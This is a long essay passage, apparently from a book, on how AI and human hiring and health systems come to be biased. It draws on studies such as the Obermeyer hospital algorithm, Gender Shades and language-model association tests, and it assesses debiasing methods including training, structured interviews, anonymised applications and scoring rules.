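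A product can be biased even if its makers held no stereotype. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, list eight sources of bias in AI systems. Only one, which they call cognitive bias, consists of the developers' own judgements and attitudes. The others include records of past discrimination, incomplete requirements and unrepresentative tests.

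### Whom the product is imagined for

In December 2009, two colleagues at an American shop posted a video of an HP computer whose webcam was meant to follow the user's face. The webcam followed the white colleague but stayed still when her Black colleague took her place. HP replied that the software looked for a contrast in brightness between the eyes and the upper cheeks and nose, and might not work well in poor light.

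The computer scientists Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus cite this complaint in a 2020 article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Kusner and Loftus suggest that software that struggles to detect Black faces probably learned mostly from white ones, though they inferred this without seeing the training data. Neither their explanation nor HP's requires the developers to have believed anything about Black people. It would be enough for the team to picture a user who looked like the people they knew and check that the camera worked for that person.

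### What the system predicts

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Health is hard to reduce to one number, so one widely used program instead predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Its developers left race out of the data.

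Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in 2019, examined this program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Their test of fairness was whether a given score means the same thing for both groups. For an outcome Y and a score R, this requires

average Y among white patients with score R = average Y among Black patients with score R

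The software passed this test when Y was cost. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. It failed when Y was health, because at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose treating each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, because they get less treatment. A correct forecast of $6,000 then means three conditions for the white patient and four for the Black patient. In the real data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. All of the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other possible causes,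 such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the patients the hospital selected automatically. To estimate the effect of an unbiased score, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share to 46.5 percent.

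They then trained three new programs on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each program scored highest.

| What the program predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
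| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, and the program still found many of the most expensive patients. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the program to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

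Doctors could have corrected the scores, because the hospital asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile. But 19.2 percent of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

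Like the recruiter in the opening example, the developers replaced the question that mattered with an easier one. Cost was a reasonable stand-in for health needs, since hospitals record it accurately and the programme was partly meant to save money. The racial gap came from the data, which reflected unequal access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to similar problems in policing software, which predicts recorded crime and so depends on where the police look, and in hiring software that predicts supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate women, a program that predicts their ratings perfectly will underrate women too.

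### Which data the system learns from, and who labels them

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had tried to build a tool that scored job applicants by comparing them with about ten years of past applications, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon abandoned the project and said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Nobody had programmed the tool to prefer men, and hiding applicants' sex would not have helped, because the tool could infer it from other words in their CVs.

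People often have to label data before a program can learn from it. To build a filter for abusive posts, for example, a company pays people to read thousands of posts and mark the offensive ones. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that people doing this work were more likely to mark tweets written in African American English as offensive, and that filters trained on their labels did the same. When the researchers told readers a tweet's likely dialect, the readers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive.

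Of these cases, the labelling study comes closest to fitting the account of social bias as a cognitive bias. The readers judged unfamiliar speech quickly, from little information, and more information improved their judgement. But hired readers made this error, and the developers' own mistake was to treat the readers' labels as the truth.

### What developers test

A team that tests its product on people who don't represent its users won't notice its earlier mistakes. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

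The photo collections that developers normally used for testing could hide such a gap, because about 80 percent or more of the faces in them had lighter skin. If darker-skinned women make up 5 percent of a test set, a program that gets 35 percent of them wrong and 1 percent of everyone else wrong has an overall error rate of only 2.7 percent.

Publishing the results helped reduce the errors. When the test was repeated the following year, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2 percent for Microsoft, 4 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, got 31 percent of them wrong.

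In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many of them wrongly identified two different people as the same person 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. But some programs developed in Asia showed no such large gap between Asian and white faces.

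That pattern suggests that where a program is developed matters, but it doesn't show why. Developers in China may think more readily of Chinese users, and they have more photographs of Chinese people to train on. NIST did not study the causes, though it named training data as a possible one. An experiment described later separates these two explanations by comparing the effects of biased programmers and biased data.

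These results are now out of date. In NIST's tests in the mid-2020s, the best programs failed to match two good-quality photographs of the same person less than 1% of the time. Differences between groups in false match rates have been harder to remove, and their size still varies widely between products.

#### Pooled results in hiring software

Averages can also hide bias in hiring software. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications that employers screened with one company's software. They applied the "four-fifths rule" from US employment law, which flags a job when one group passes at less than 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. Of the applications from Black people, 26 percent went to jobs that failed this test for Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figure was 15 percent.

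According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), racial disparities in the software's recommendations disappeared when the researchers pooled all the jobs. Suppose the software recommends 60 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group applies in equal numbers for both kinds of job, the software recommends 40 percent of each group overall, although a Black finance applicant is half as likely to be recommended as a white one.

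Failing the four-fifths test doesn't prove that the software misjudged anyone, because applicants for a job may differ in qualifications. The researchers' other main finding holds whether or not they do. People who applied for several jobs were rejected from all of them more often than they would have been if each employer had decided independently. Stanford HAI reports no such pattern in the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues sent to large companies. Employers' biases can partly cancel out, but not if the employers all use the same software.

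### Where the bias came from

None of these cases includes good evidence that a developer held a stereotype about the group that was disadvantaged. Stereotypes may matter less in software than people suppose, or they may be hard to document. A company can keep its training data for years, but it is unlikely to have recorded why nobody suggested testing on darker-skinned faces.

The cases show developers using mental shortcuts that had nothing to do with social groups. They treated cost as a measure of need, past hires as a measure of talent, and a convenient set of photographs as representative of all people. These shortcuts harmed particular groups because the data reflected existing inequality or included few people from those groups.

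Some biases arise without a stereotype or a record of discrimination. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology on social media in 191 countries and asked for it to reach men and women equally. More men saw it because advertisers pay more to reach young women and the system was designed to save money. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a newer example, in which the preference is unrelated to the candidate's quality. This preference would disadvantage a group only if that group used different writing tools or none.

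### Stereotypes that language models learn

Language models learn from text written by people, so they can pick up stereotypes that no developer chose. Developers then train them to avoid prejudiced statements. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai, who led the Toma City experiments, and three colleagues examined whether this later training removes the stereotypes.

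They adapted the Implicit Association Test. A model receives a shuffled list of words, some about careers and some about family, and has to put a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" beside each one. The score is

score = share of career words given to the man + share of family words given to the woman − 1

Scores range from −1 for a model that always reverses the stereotype to 1 for one that always follows it, and an even-handed model scores about 0. For example, a model that assigns six of seven career words to Ben and five of seven family words to Julia scores 0.57. The researchers tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health and found significant bias in the expected direction on 15, although the same models showed little bias when asked directly.

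The result partly resembles that of a person who sincerely rejects a stereotype but still has the association, though the human test measures reaction times and this one measures choices. When a model has to put one of two names beside "salary", its choice may also reflect which pairing is more common in writing rather than a belief about which should be.

#### What reasoning changes

If a model's stereotyped answers come from quick association, having it reason in writing before it answers might reduce them, much as slow judgement can correct fast judgement in people. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning, 50 times for each.

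| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the scores of GPT and Claude by more than two thirds and made no significant difference to the other two models. It helped most with the stereotype that links Black people with guilt, and least with words such as "dark" and "fat", which have many meanings unrelated to people.

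A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. Some neutral words often appear with negative or positive ones, as "cause" does with "damage" and "restore" does with "peace". Both people and models link such words with bad or good things. Reasoning did not reduce these links in any of the models. Apsel and Jones therefore suggest that reasoning gives some models a chance to apply the values their developers trained into them, though the associations may remain.

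Apsel and Jones could isolate the effect of reasoning better in Claude and Gemini, where they switched it on and off, than in GPT, where they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested. A low score on the word test also doesn't guarantee fair decisions, since o3 did well on it but segregated applicants heavily in the Toma City hiring game.

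Training a model to avoid talking about race may increase its implicit bias. *Aligned but blind* (2025), another paper that Bai co-wrote, concludes that it does so by making the model less aware of race. Telling a model that a tendency is a bias may also do little to stop the model from adopting it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and a Chinese model, Qwen, reports that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models then showed the same tendency, even when the text described it as a bias. The study covered only choices about money, but if the result holds for stereotypes, writing that criticises them could help to teach them to models.

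### Whether reviewers correct or copy a biased recommendation

In 2024 the University of Washington reported that three language models ranking CVs favoured white-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names only 11 percent of the time. Employers often respond to worries about biased software by having a person make the final decision.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, report the full results of the experiment mentioned earlier, which tested whether people would correct such a bias. They gave 528 Americans a job description and five CVs, and asked them to choose three people to interview within four minutes. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore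 had to choose more people from one group than the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner.

| Whom the AI system recommended | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Mostly candidates from the other group | 25% |
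| Only candidates from the other group | 9% |

Participants followed the system's recommendations about equally whether these matched or contradicted their own stereotypes, so they seem to have been deferring to its advice rather than following it only because it confirmed what they already believed. Their scores on a race Implicit Association Test did not help predict their choices. Those who called the recommendations poor still largely followed them. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates.

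The design probably exaggerates how much people defer. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the system and may have used it as a tie-breaker. They were also online volunteers with little time and nothing at stake. But professionals did no better in an experiment reported by the EU Policy Lab (2025), in which about 1,400 personnel and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

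Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search CVs with names, photographs and gender hidden. Before they start, software shows them a list of recommended candidates, which they can ignore. The researchers compared the rates at which suitably qualified women and men were selected, with a score of 1 meaning equal rates. The software's own lists scored no higher than 0.70. Recruiters' picks from those lists scored 0.79, and the candidates they found through their own searches scored 0.81. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then did their own search.

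Recruiters at Jobindex could look beyond the software's list, whereas participants in the American experiment could only choose among five people. The recruiters also examined about 106 CVs per vacancy and couldn't see a candidate's gender. Any of these differences could explain why they partly corrected the software's bias instead of copying it. The study was not a randomised experiment, though. Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often based on how hard the vacancy seemed or its industry, so the vacancies may account for some of the difference. One of the two researchers also works for Jobindex.

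## Whether bias training and changed decision procedures reduce discrimination

The account's last claim is that methods for correcting judgement should also reduce discrimination. An organisation can apply these methods to decision-makers, usually through training, or to the procedure they follow. Axt and To classify debiasing methods by what the methods change. The table uses their classification and gives their reported results for bias between groups.

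| What the method changes | Example | Effect on bias between groups | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decider's ability | Practice with feedback | Less favouritism towards attractive applicants | Mock admissions |
| The decider's motivation | Rewards for accuracy | None | Mock admissions |
| The decider's motivation | Having to justify the decision | Less favouritism towards one's own group | Hypothetical rewards |
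| How the decider uses the information | Scoring rules, considering the opposite | Untested | None yet |
| How the information appears | Frequencies instead of percentages | Untested | None yet |
| How the decision is structured | Criteria set in advance | Less gender bias | Mock hiring |
| How the decision is structured | Defaults | Smaller gender gap | Laboratory and real decisions |

Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025), in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, compared the two approaches across 38 studies of people acting as recruiters, teachers, doctors, jurors or police officers. Of the 18 studies that changed how people made decisions, 14 clearly reduced bias across the whole sample, compared with 7 of the 18 that tried to change the people themselves. The other two studies combined the approaches.

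The contrast is less solid than it looks from the counts, because half of the 14 successful studies tested the same idea, changing how a page groups the candidates. Only two of the 38 studies found a strong effect in real professional work. One introduced a protocol for managing childbirth, and the other trained police officers.

### What an hour of training changes

More than half of midsized and large American employers offer diversity training. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, report inviting 10,983 salaried employees of a large global organisation to take an hour of online training, which 3,016 people in 63 countries began. The researchers randomly assigned them to a course on stereotypes or one of similar length and style on active listening. The stereotype course explained how stereotypes affect work, showed people their own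 results on the gender and career version of the IAT, and had them practise ways to overcome bias.

At the end of the course, employees who had learned about stereotypes scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on support for women than the comparison group, enough to move an average person to about the 56th percentile of that group. They were also more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people (0.22 standard deviations) and chose more inclusive responses to imagined situations at work (0.15).

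To measure behaviour, the organisation later sent everyone three invitations that seemed unrelated to the course.

| Weeks after recruitment ended | Invitation | Overall effect on treatment of women | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nominate up to five colleagues for an informal mentoring coffee | None | Women in the United States nominated more women |
| 6 | Nominate a colleague for excellence | None | No group clearly |
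| 14 | Offer to phone a new employee, described as a man or as a woman | None | Women became readier to speak to a woman |

In the United States, women nominated about one extra woman for every five women who took the stereotype course, largely because they sought out senior colleagues. Racial minority employees there also nominated more minority colleagues for excellence. Men did not clearly change on any of the measures, although employers usually hope such courses will change the dominant group's behaviour.

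Attitudes changed most among employees outside the United States, who were initially less supportive of women, but behaviour changed mostly in groups that were already supportive. The attitude scores may also overstate the change, since people answered the questions right after a course that made the desired answers obvious. The behavioural results are more trustworthy because nobody knew they were part of a study of the course. The employees had volunteered for the training, so a compulsory course might be less effective.

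Longer training worked better in the police study that Merla and colleagues review. Officers spent about 12 hours in classes and simulators, practising fair treatment and getting immediate feedback. They then treated people better in real encounters, especially people of low socioeconomic status, and complaints of discrimination fell over ten months. In another study, trainees judged workplace misunderstandings between majority and minority employees, received corrections, and discussed and acted out the situations. Afterwards they rated Arab and Moroccan applicants more favourably, but the improvement faded within three months.

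### Weakening automatic associations

Some training aims to weaken the associations that the IAT measures, in the hope that people will then treat others more fairly. This can work only if the change lasts and affects behaviour. Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested whether it lasts. In two experiments with 6,321 students, they tried the nine methods that had lowered scores on a race IAT in an earlier comparison of 18.

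In one method, students read a vivid story in which a white man attacks them and a Black man rescues them. Another had students fake the test. The table gives five results from the larger experiment, in which students came back about two days later on average. Each figure is the drop in scores relative to an untreated group, in standard deviations.

| Method | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
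| Faking the test | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Story with a Black rescuer | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| A specific plan for overriding the bias | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| A competition with a mixed set of allies and rivals | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| A reminder of the value of multiculturalism | 0.30 | 0.11 |

None of the nine methods had a reliable effect at follow-up. The specific plan came closest, but the researchers attributed its result to chance because they had made so many comparisons. How soon the students returned made no difference, so the effects had probably disappeared before most of them came back. Faking lowered scores too, so a lower score doesn't always mean a weaker association.

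*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures could change implicit measures, but usually by less than 0.30 standard deviations. They produced only trivial changes in behaviour, which the changes in implicit measures did not explain. Forscher and colleagues also found signs that the published effects on implicit measures were too large.

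Most of these studies used a single short session, so the analysis provides little evidence about longer programmes. Only about one sample in six included a measure of behaviour. Results from one longer programme, which treats prejudice as a habit to break, suggest that training may work in some way other than by reducing implicit bias. Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017) found that implicit bias fell equally among people who had taken the training and people who had not, but the trained group stayed more concerned about discrimination for at least two weeks. Among the participants whom the researchers could recruit again two years later, those who had been trained were more likely to object, on a public online forum, to an essay endorsing racial stereotypes.

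### When awareness backfires

Trainers often tell people that everyone is biased, partly to make them less defensive. Duguid and Thomas-Hunt (2015) found in *Condoning stereotyping?* that this message can increase stereotyping. People who heard that stereotyping is common rated women as more family-oriented and less career-oriented than did people who heard that it is rare. Darden, the business school where Thomas-Hunt teaches, reports that in another experiment, managers who heard that many people stereotype were less willing to work with women.

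The researchers argue that people follow what others do, so a message meant as a warning makes stereotyping seem normal. A message about people's efforts to overcome stereotypes should then have the opposite effect. The British Psychological Society reports that men who heard that everyone tries to overcome their stereotypes were fairer than men who heard nothing.

Teaching people that stereotypes are pervasive does not always backfire. The course that Chang and colleagues tested did this, and they found no sign of a backlash. Their course was voluntary and, unlike a bare statement that stereotyping is common, included strategies for acting differently.

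A milder problem is that warnings often have no effect. Axt and To describe a mock admissions task in which people favoured attractive applicants just as much when warned that age, attractiveness, gender and race might sway them. They suggest that people already want to be fair but don't know how far, or in which direction, to correct themselves. A more specific warning can help. Merla and colleagues review a hiring study in which an on-screen reminder that age can bias evaluation turned attention to relevant skills and narrowed or removed the gap in ratings between older and younger applicants. Jurors who got general instructions about implicit bias discussed it more, but the racial gap in their verdicts did not shrink, and some overcorrected.

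#### Learning one's own test result

Personal feedback seems more specific than a general warning, but it can also have unwanted effects. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Owen and Rury (2026) gave 876 students at a selective American university a link to an IAT on gender and science. They randomly assigned 418 of them to see their results, with a note explaining that automatic associations need not determine their behavior. They sent the message again in November, just before students registered for spring courses. They hoped women would become more likely to choose STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

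Instead, men became 8.6 percentage points more likely to take a STEM course the next term. Women and non-binary students became 5.4 points less likely to, though this drop could be due to chance. The drop was larger, at 17.6 points, among Black, Hispanic and Native American women and non-binary students, and it also appeared among poorer and less academically prepared women. The effect did not depend on which result a student received, so the reminder of the stereotype may have mattered more than the feedback. Owen and Rury suggest the explanation is stereotype threat, in which reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group harms their performance or sense of belonging.

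These subgroups were small, and about a fifth of the students never saw a result because they didn't finish the test. The experiment also suggests that IAT scores may reveal little about behaviour. Among students who took the test again, the message weakened men's association between men and science by about a third of a standard deviation, even though men as a whole had moved towards science courses. But fewer than 300 students took both tests, so the two results come from different groups.

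Feedback has reduced bias among people who were judging others. Owen and Rury cite an experiment by Alberto Alesina and colleagues, in which Italian teachers who learned their own IAT results on immigrants then graded immigrant pupils less harshly relative to native ones. They also cite a study by Anne Boring and Arnaud Philippe, in which students who read about implicit bias while filling in teaching evaluations discriminated less by gender. Both studies measured real evaluations. Awareness may therefore be more useful to people who assess others than to members of the stereotyped group, who may respond by doubting themselves.

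### Rewards and practice

Rewarding accuracy did not help in the admissions task either. The reward was a donation to a charity of the participant's choice, a weak incentive, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of a large payment. But Axt and To doubt that a lack of motivation is the obstacle. Of more than 33,000 responses collected online in 2021, 91 percent were above the midpoint of a scale of personal motivation to avoid prejudice against Black people. Some people probably overstated their motivation, but if most answered sincerely, a reward would only make them try harder with the same faulty method. The exploration bonus in the Toma City game worked because it rewarded a different choice.

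Practice with feedback can teach people a better way to judge applicants. A contest compared 30 ways of reducing favouritism towards attractive applicants. In the most effective one, people assessed practice applications and immediately learned whether they had judged the qualifications correctly.

This method requires knowing the right answer. Weather forecasters learn it the next day, but real recruiters seldom do. An employer could use past applicants whose later performance it knows, but those are only the people it chose to hire. The skill also may not transfer to other kinds of judgment. Axt and To cite a study in which forecasters were more overconfident than university students on general knowledge questions.

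### Training at the moment of decision

Managers may take bias training months before they next hire someone. Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring*, tested a shorter course timed to hiring. They randomly divided managers at a telecommunications and engineering company of about 100,000 employees into three groups. Managers in one group got an email with a link to a seven-minute video when applications for a job were ready to review.

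In the video, two senior executives asked managers to assess skills and think about which perspectives their team lacked, and said that the company wanted to reflect the diversity of society. A second group got a similar video about building effective teams that did not mention diversity, and a third got no video. Managers could ignore the video, and the researchers included all of them in the analysis, whether or not they watched it. The main analysis covered 10,433 vacancies in 2022. The table compares the diversity video with no video.

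| Applicants | Increase in chance of shortlisting | Increase in chance of hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.0 points (12%) | Not statistically significant |
| People from outside the country of the job | 2.7 points (13%) | 2.1 points (20%) |
| Women from outside the country of the job | 2.1 points (28%) | 1.2 points (41%) |

The video about effective teams had no significant effect compared with no video. The diversity video had its strongest effects in the company's home country, where women were also about a third more likely to be hired. The results for nationality are a little less certain than those for women, because the researchers had planned only the analysis of women in advance. They turned to nationality because the company could not supply data on race.

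There is good reason to expect timing to matter, because changes in associations can vanish within days, as Lai and colleagues found, and a manager with a pile of applications can use advice at once. But this experiment cannot confirm that timing made the difference, because the video also differed from ordinary training in length, focus on hiring and the seniority of its speakers. One result counts against timing, since managers who filled several vacancies got the email only once, and Arslan and colleagues found no sign that its effect weakened for later vacancies.

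Arslan and colleagues accept that the managers may have changed what they were looking for, or simply complied with a senior executive's request, rather than become better judges of candidates. The study measured who got the jobs but not how well they did them, so it is strong evidence that a short message can change real hiring but weak evidence that it corrects errors of judgement.

### Settling the criteria first

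An evaluator can discriminate without misjudging any fact about an applicant, by changing how much each fact counts. Suppose a man scores 8 for experience and 5 for education, and a woman scores 5 and 8. The man wins by 6.8 to 6.2 if experience counts for 60 percent and education for 40, and the woman wins by the same margin if those weights are reversed. An evaluator who sets the weights after seeing the applicants can justify either choice and sincerely believe that he or she chose them beforehand.

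In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked students to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and the researchers varied which of these was the man. Students tended to favour the man either way, but the bias shrank when they had to decide which quality mattered more before seeing the candidates.

Later experiments had similar results. In a mock trivia contest, people who committed to objective criteria, such as past scores, before choosing a partner discriminated less by gender, nationality and weight. In the contest of 30 methods, the most successful entries other than practice with feedback also had people commit to criteria, either their own or the researchers'. All of this evidence comes from students or online volunteers making hypothetical choices.

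Committing to criteria in advance doesn't make them fair. Duke Power's diploma rule, for example, was set in advance. Axt and To describe a loan officer who commits to judging applicants by their payment history. Black Americans have lower credit scores on average, partly because of past policies such as redlining, the refusal of loans in Black neighbourhoods, so this seemingly objective criterion can still disadvantage them.

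### Structured interviews and marking guides

Even with fixed weights, an evaluator can give two people different scores for the same answer. The live coding interviews described earlier had separate scales for each skill, yet women still got lower ratings. A structured interview is meant to prevent this by asking every candidate the same questions and defining what each score means. For a question about handling an angry customer, a 1 might mean that the candidate blamed the customer, and a 5 that the candidate found the cause and followed up. The interviewer then has to match the answer to a description, relying less on a general impression.

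Merla and colleagues report that interviews with such scales reduced the influence of stereotypes, and that a detailed marking guide removed a racial gap in how teachers graded pupils' work. Structured interviews also predict job performance better than unstructured ones. A 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues put the average correlation between interview ratings and later performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. These correlations come from real jobs, but they measure accuracy, not how interviews treat different groups.

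The childbirth protocol shows the clearest effect of a procedure on unequal treatment in real work. It specified in advance which measurements should prompt which steps during labour, so doctors had less room to treat similar patients differently. Caesarean rates fell among Black patients and their babies' health improved, with no harm to other patients and no extra time needed to use the protocol. Hospitals can write such rules because they measure the progress of labour and its outcome, whereas employers know much less about what makes a good hire.

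### Hiding applicants' names

If a recruiter doesn't know an applicant's group, stereotypes about it should not affect the decision. The best-known example is orchestras holding auditions behind a screen. In 2000, Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse estimated that a screen raised a woman's chance of getting through some preliminary rounds by about half. Their estimates had wide margins of error, though, and in semi-final rounds women seemed to do worse behind the screen.

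Trials of anonymous job applications have had mixed results. Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans studied parts of the city administration in Gothenburg, Sweden, that removed names from applications. Women and people of non-Western origin became more likely to get an interview. Women also got more job offers, but applicants of non-Western origin did not. Anonymity ends at the interview, so removing names may only postpone discrimination.

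In a randomised trial in France, Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon found that anonymous CVs hurt the applicants they were meant to help. The public employment service sent CVs without names to some of the firms that agreed to take part, and ordinary CVs to the others. Firms that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods. Anonymity widened the gap in interview rates between these applicants and others by about 10 percentage points.

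The researchers offer two explanations. The firms that volunteered were probably those already inclined to treat minorities well, and anonymity stopped them from doing so. Recruiters who see a name may also make allowances for a gap in employment or weak French if they know the applicant has faced obstacles, but without the name, the same gap counts against the applicant.

The Australian government's behavioural economics unit reached a similar result in 2017, when more than 2,000 public servants shortlisted applicants for an imaginary senior job. The public servants slightly favoured women and minority applicants when they could identify them, so removing names would have reduced diversity. Merla and colleagues describe a study of American hospitals that hid applicants' identities when choosing trainee doctors. The study found no change, but there was no gap to remove.

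Hiding names should therefore help a group that evaluators would otherwise discriminate against, and harm one they would otherwise favour. An employer can check which effect to expect by comparing each group's selection rates with and without names before adopting the practice. Even without names, a human reader can infer an applicant's sex from other words in a CV, as Amazon's abandoned hiring tool did.

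### Defaults, shortlists and page layout

A default is what happens if nobody makes a choice. When people must put themselves forward for a competition, men enter more often than women. Joyce He, Sonia Kang and Nicola Lacetera changed the default so that people were entered unless they opted out, and women then competed as often as men. Defaults work partly because people tend to leave things as they are, and partly because they take the default as a sign of what the organiser expects.

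This result held in real decisions as well as in the laboratory, which is unusual among these methods. But the method changes who applies, not how evaluators judge the applicants. Axt and To suggest the same approach for leadership programmes, so that everyone eligible is a candidate unless they decline.

Other changes affect evaluators directly:

- **Longer shortlists:** Evaluators who had to name six candidates for a male-dominated job instead of three included more women. Axt and To report that they were also more likely to choose a woman in the end, but Merla and colleagues report no change in final selections.
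- **Decoys:** When two candidates are hard to compare, adding a third who resembles one of them but is clearly worse makes that candidate's strengths stand out. In a mock hiring task, this helped women who did not fit the stereotype of being warm.
- **Side-by-side comparison:** Evaluators discriminated less against women when they saw men and women on the same screen than when they saw them one at a time.
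- **Grouping:** When a page put the majority candidates in one group and listed minority candidates one by one, evaluators chose more minority candidates.

Grouping can also have the reverse effect. Evaluators chose fewer minority candidates when the page grouped those candidates and listed the majority individually. The layout draws attention to candidates listed individually, but does not make evaluators better at judging merit. Longer shortlists and side-by-side comparison are easier to defend as aids to judgement, because longer shortlists give evaluators more candidates to consider and side-by-side comparison gives them a better basis for choosing. Researchers tested all four methods mainly in simplified hiring tasks.

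### Simple scoring rules

Scoring rules go further than fixed criteria, because they also combine the scores. Axt and To describe how the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined graduate admissions in his own department. Professors read each file and gave the applicant an overall rating from 1 to 6. Dawes compared these ratings with a simple sum:

score = z(grades) + z(entrance test) + z(quality of undergraduate college)

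Here z is how many standard deviations an applicant is above or below the average applicant on a measure, which puts the three measures on the same scale. If the average grade is 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a grade of 3.8 gives a z of 1.5. If the same applicant is one standard deviation below average on the test and exactly average on the third measure, they score 0.5 in total. This sum predicted students' first-year performance better than the professors' ratings did.

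The rule does better than a professor because it gives the same fact the same weight every time, whereas a professor may give more weight to test scores in the morning and to recommendation letters in the afternoon. For the same reason, the rule can't penalize a woman more than a man for the same weak test score.

The same approach works with very few facts. In a study of more than 100,000 decisions by American judges about whether to release defendants before trial, a rule based only on a defendant's age and record of missing court dates predicted future missed appearances better than the judges' decisions did. In car insurance, four factors performed about as well as the twelve or more that insurers use. These studies used real records but measured accuracy, and as of 2024, Axt and To knew of no study that had tested whether such rules reduce discrimination between groups.

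Accuracy alone may not be enough. A rule that uses age treats people differently because of their social group. One of the four insurance factors is the driver's area of residence, and many people object to its use when it correlates with race. A rule can also accurately predict the wrong thing, as the hospital software did when it predicted cost. Axt and To recommend choosing criteria that predict the outcome and also fit the organisation's values about representation, but these aims can conflict, and a formula can't determine which should take priority.

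People may also decline to follow the rule. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and recommended release without a money bond for defendants at low or moderate risk. The economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

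## Whether diverse teams build less biased technology

Scoring rules and blind applications can only correct a bias that somebody has already thought of. Another remedy is to change who does the work. If a Black engineer had sat in front of HP's webcam during testing, the team might have learned that it didn't follow Black faces before customers did. People who argue for diverse teams usually make three claims at once:

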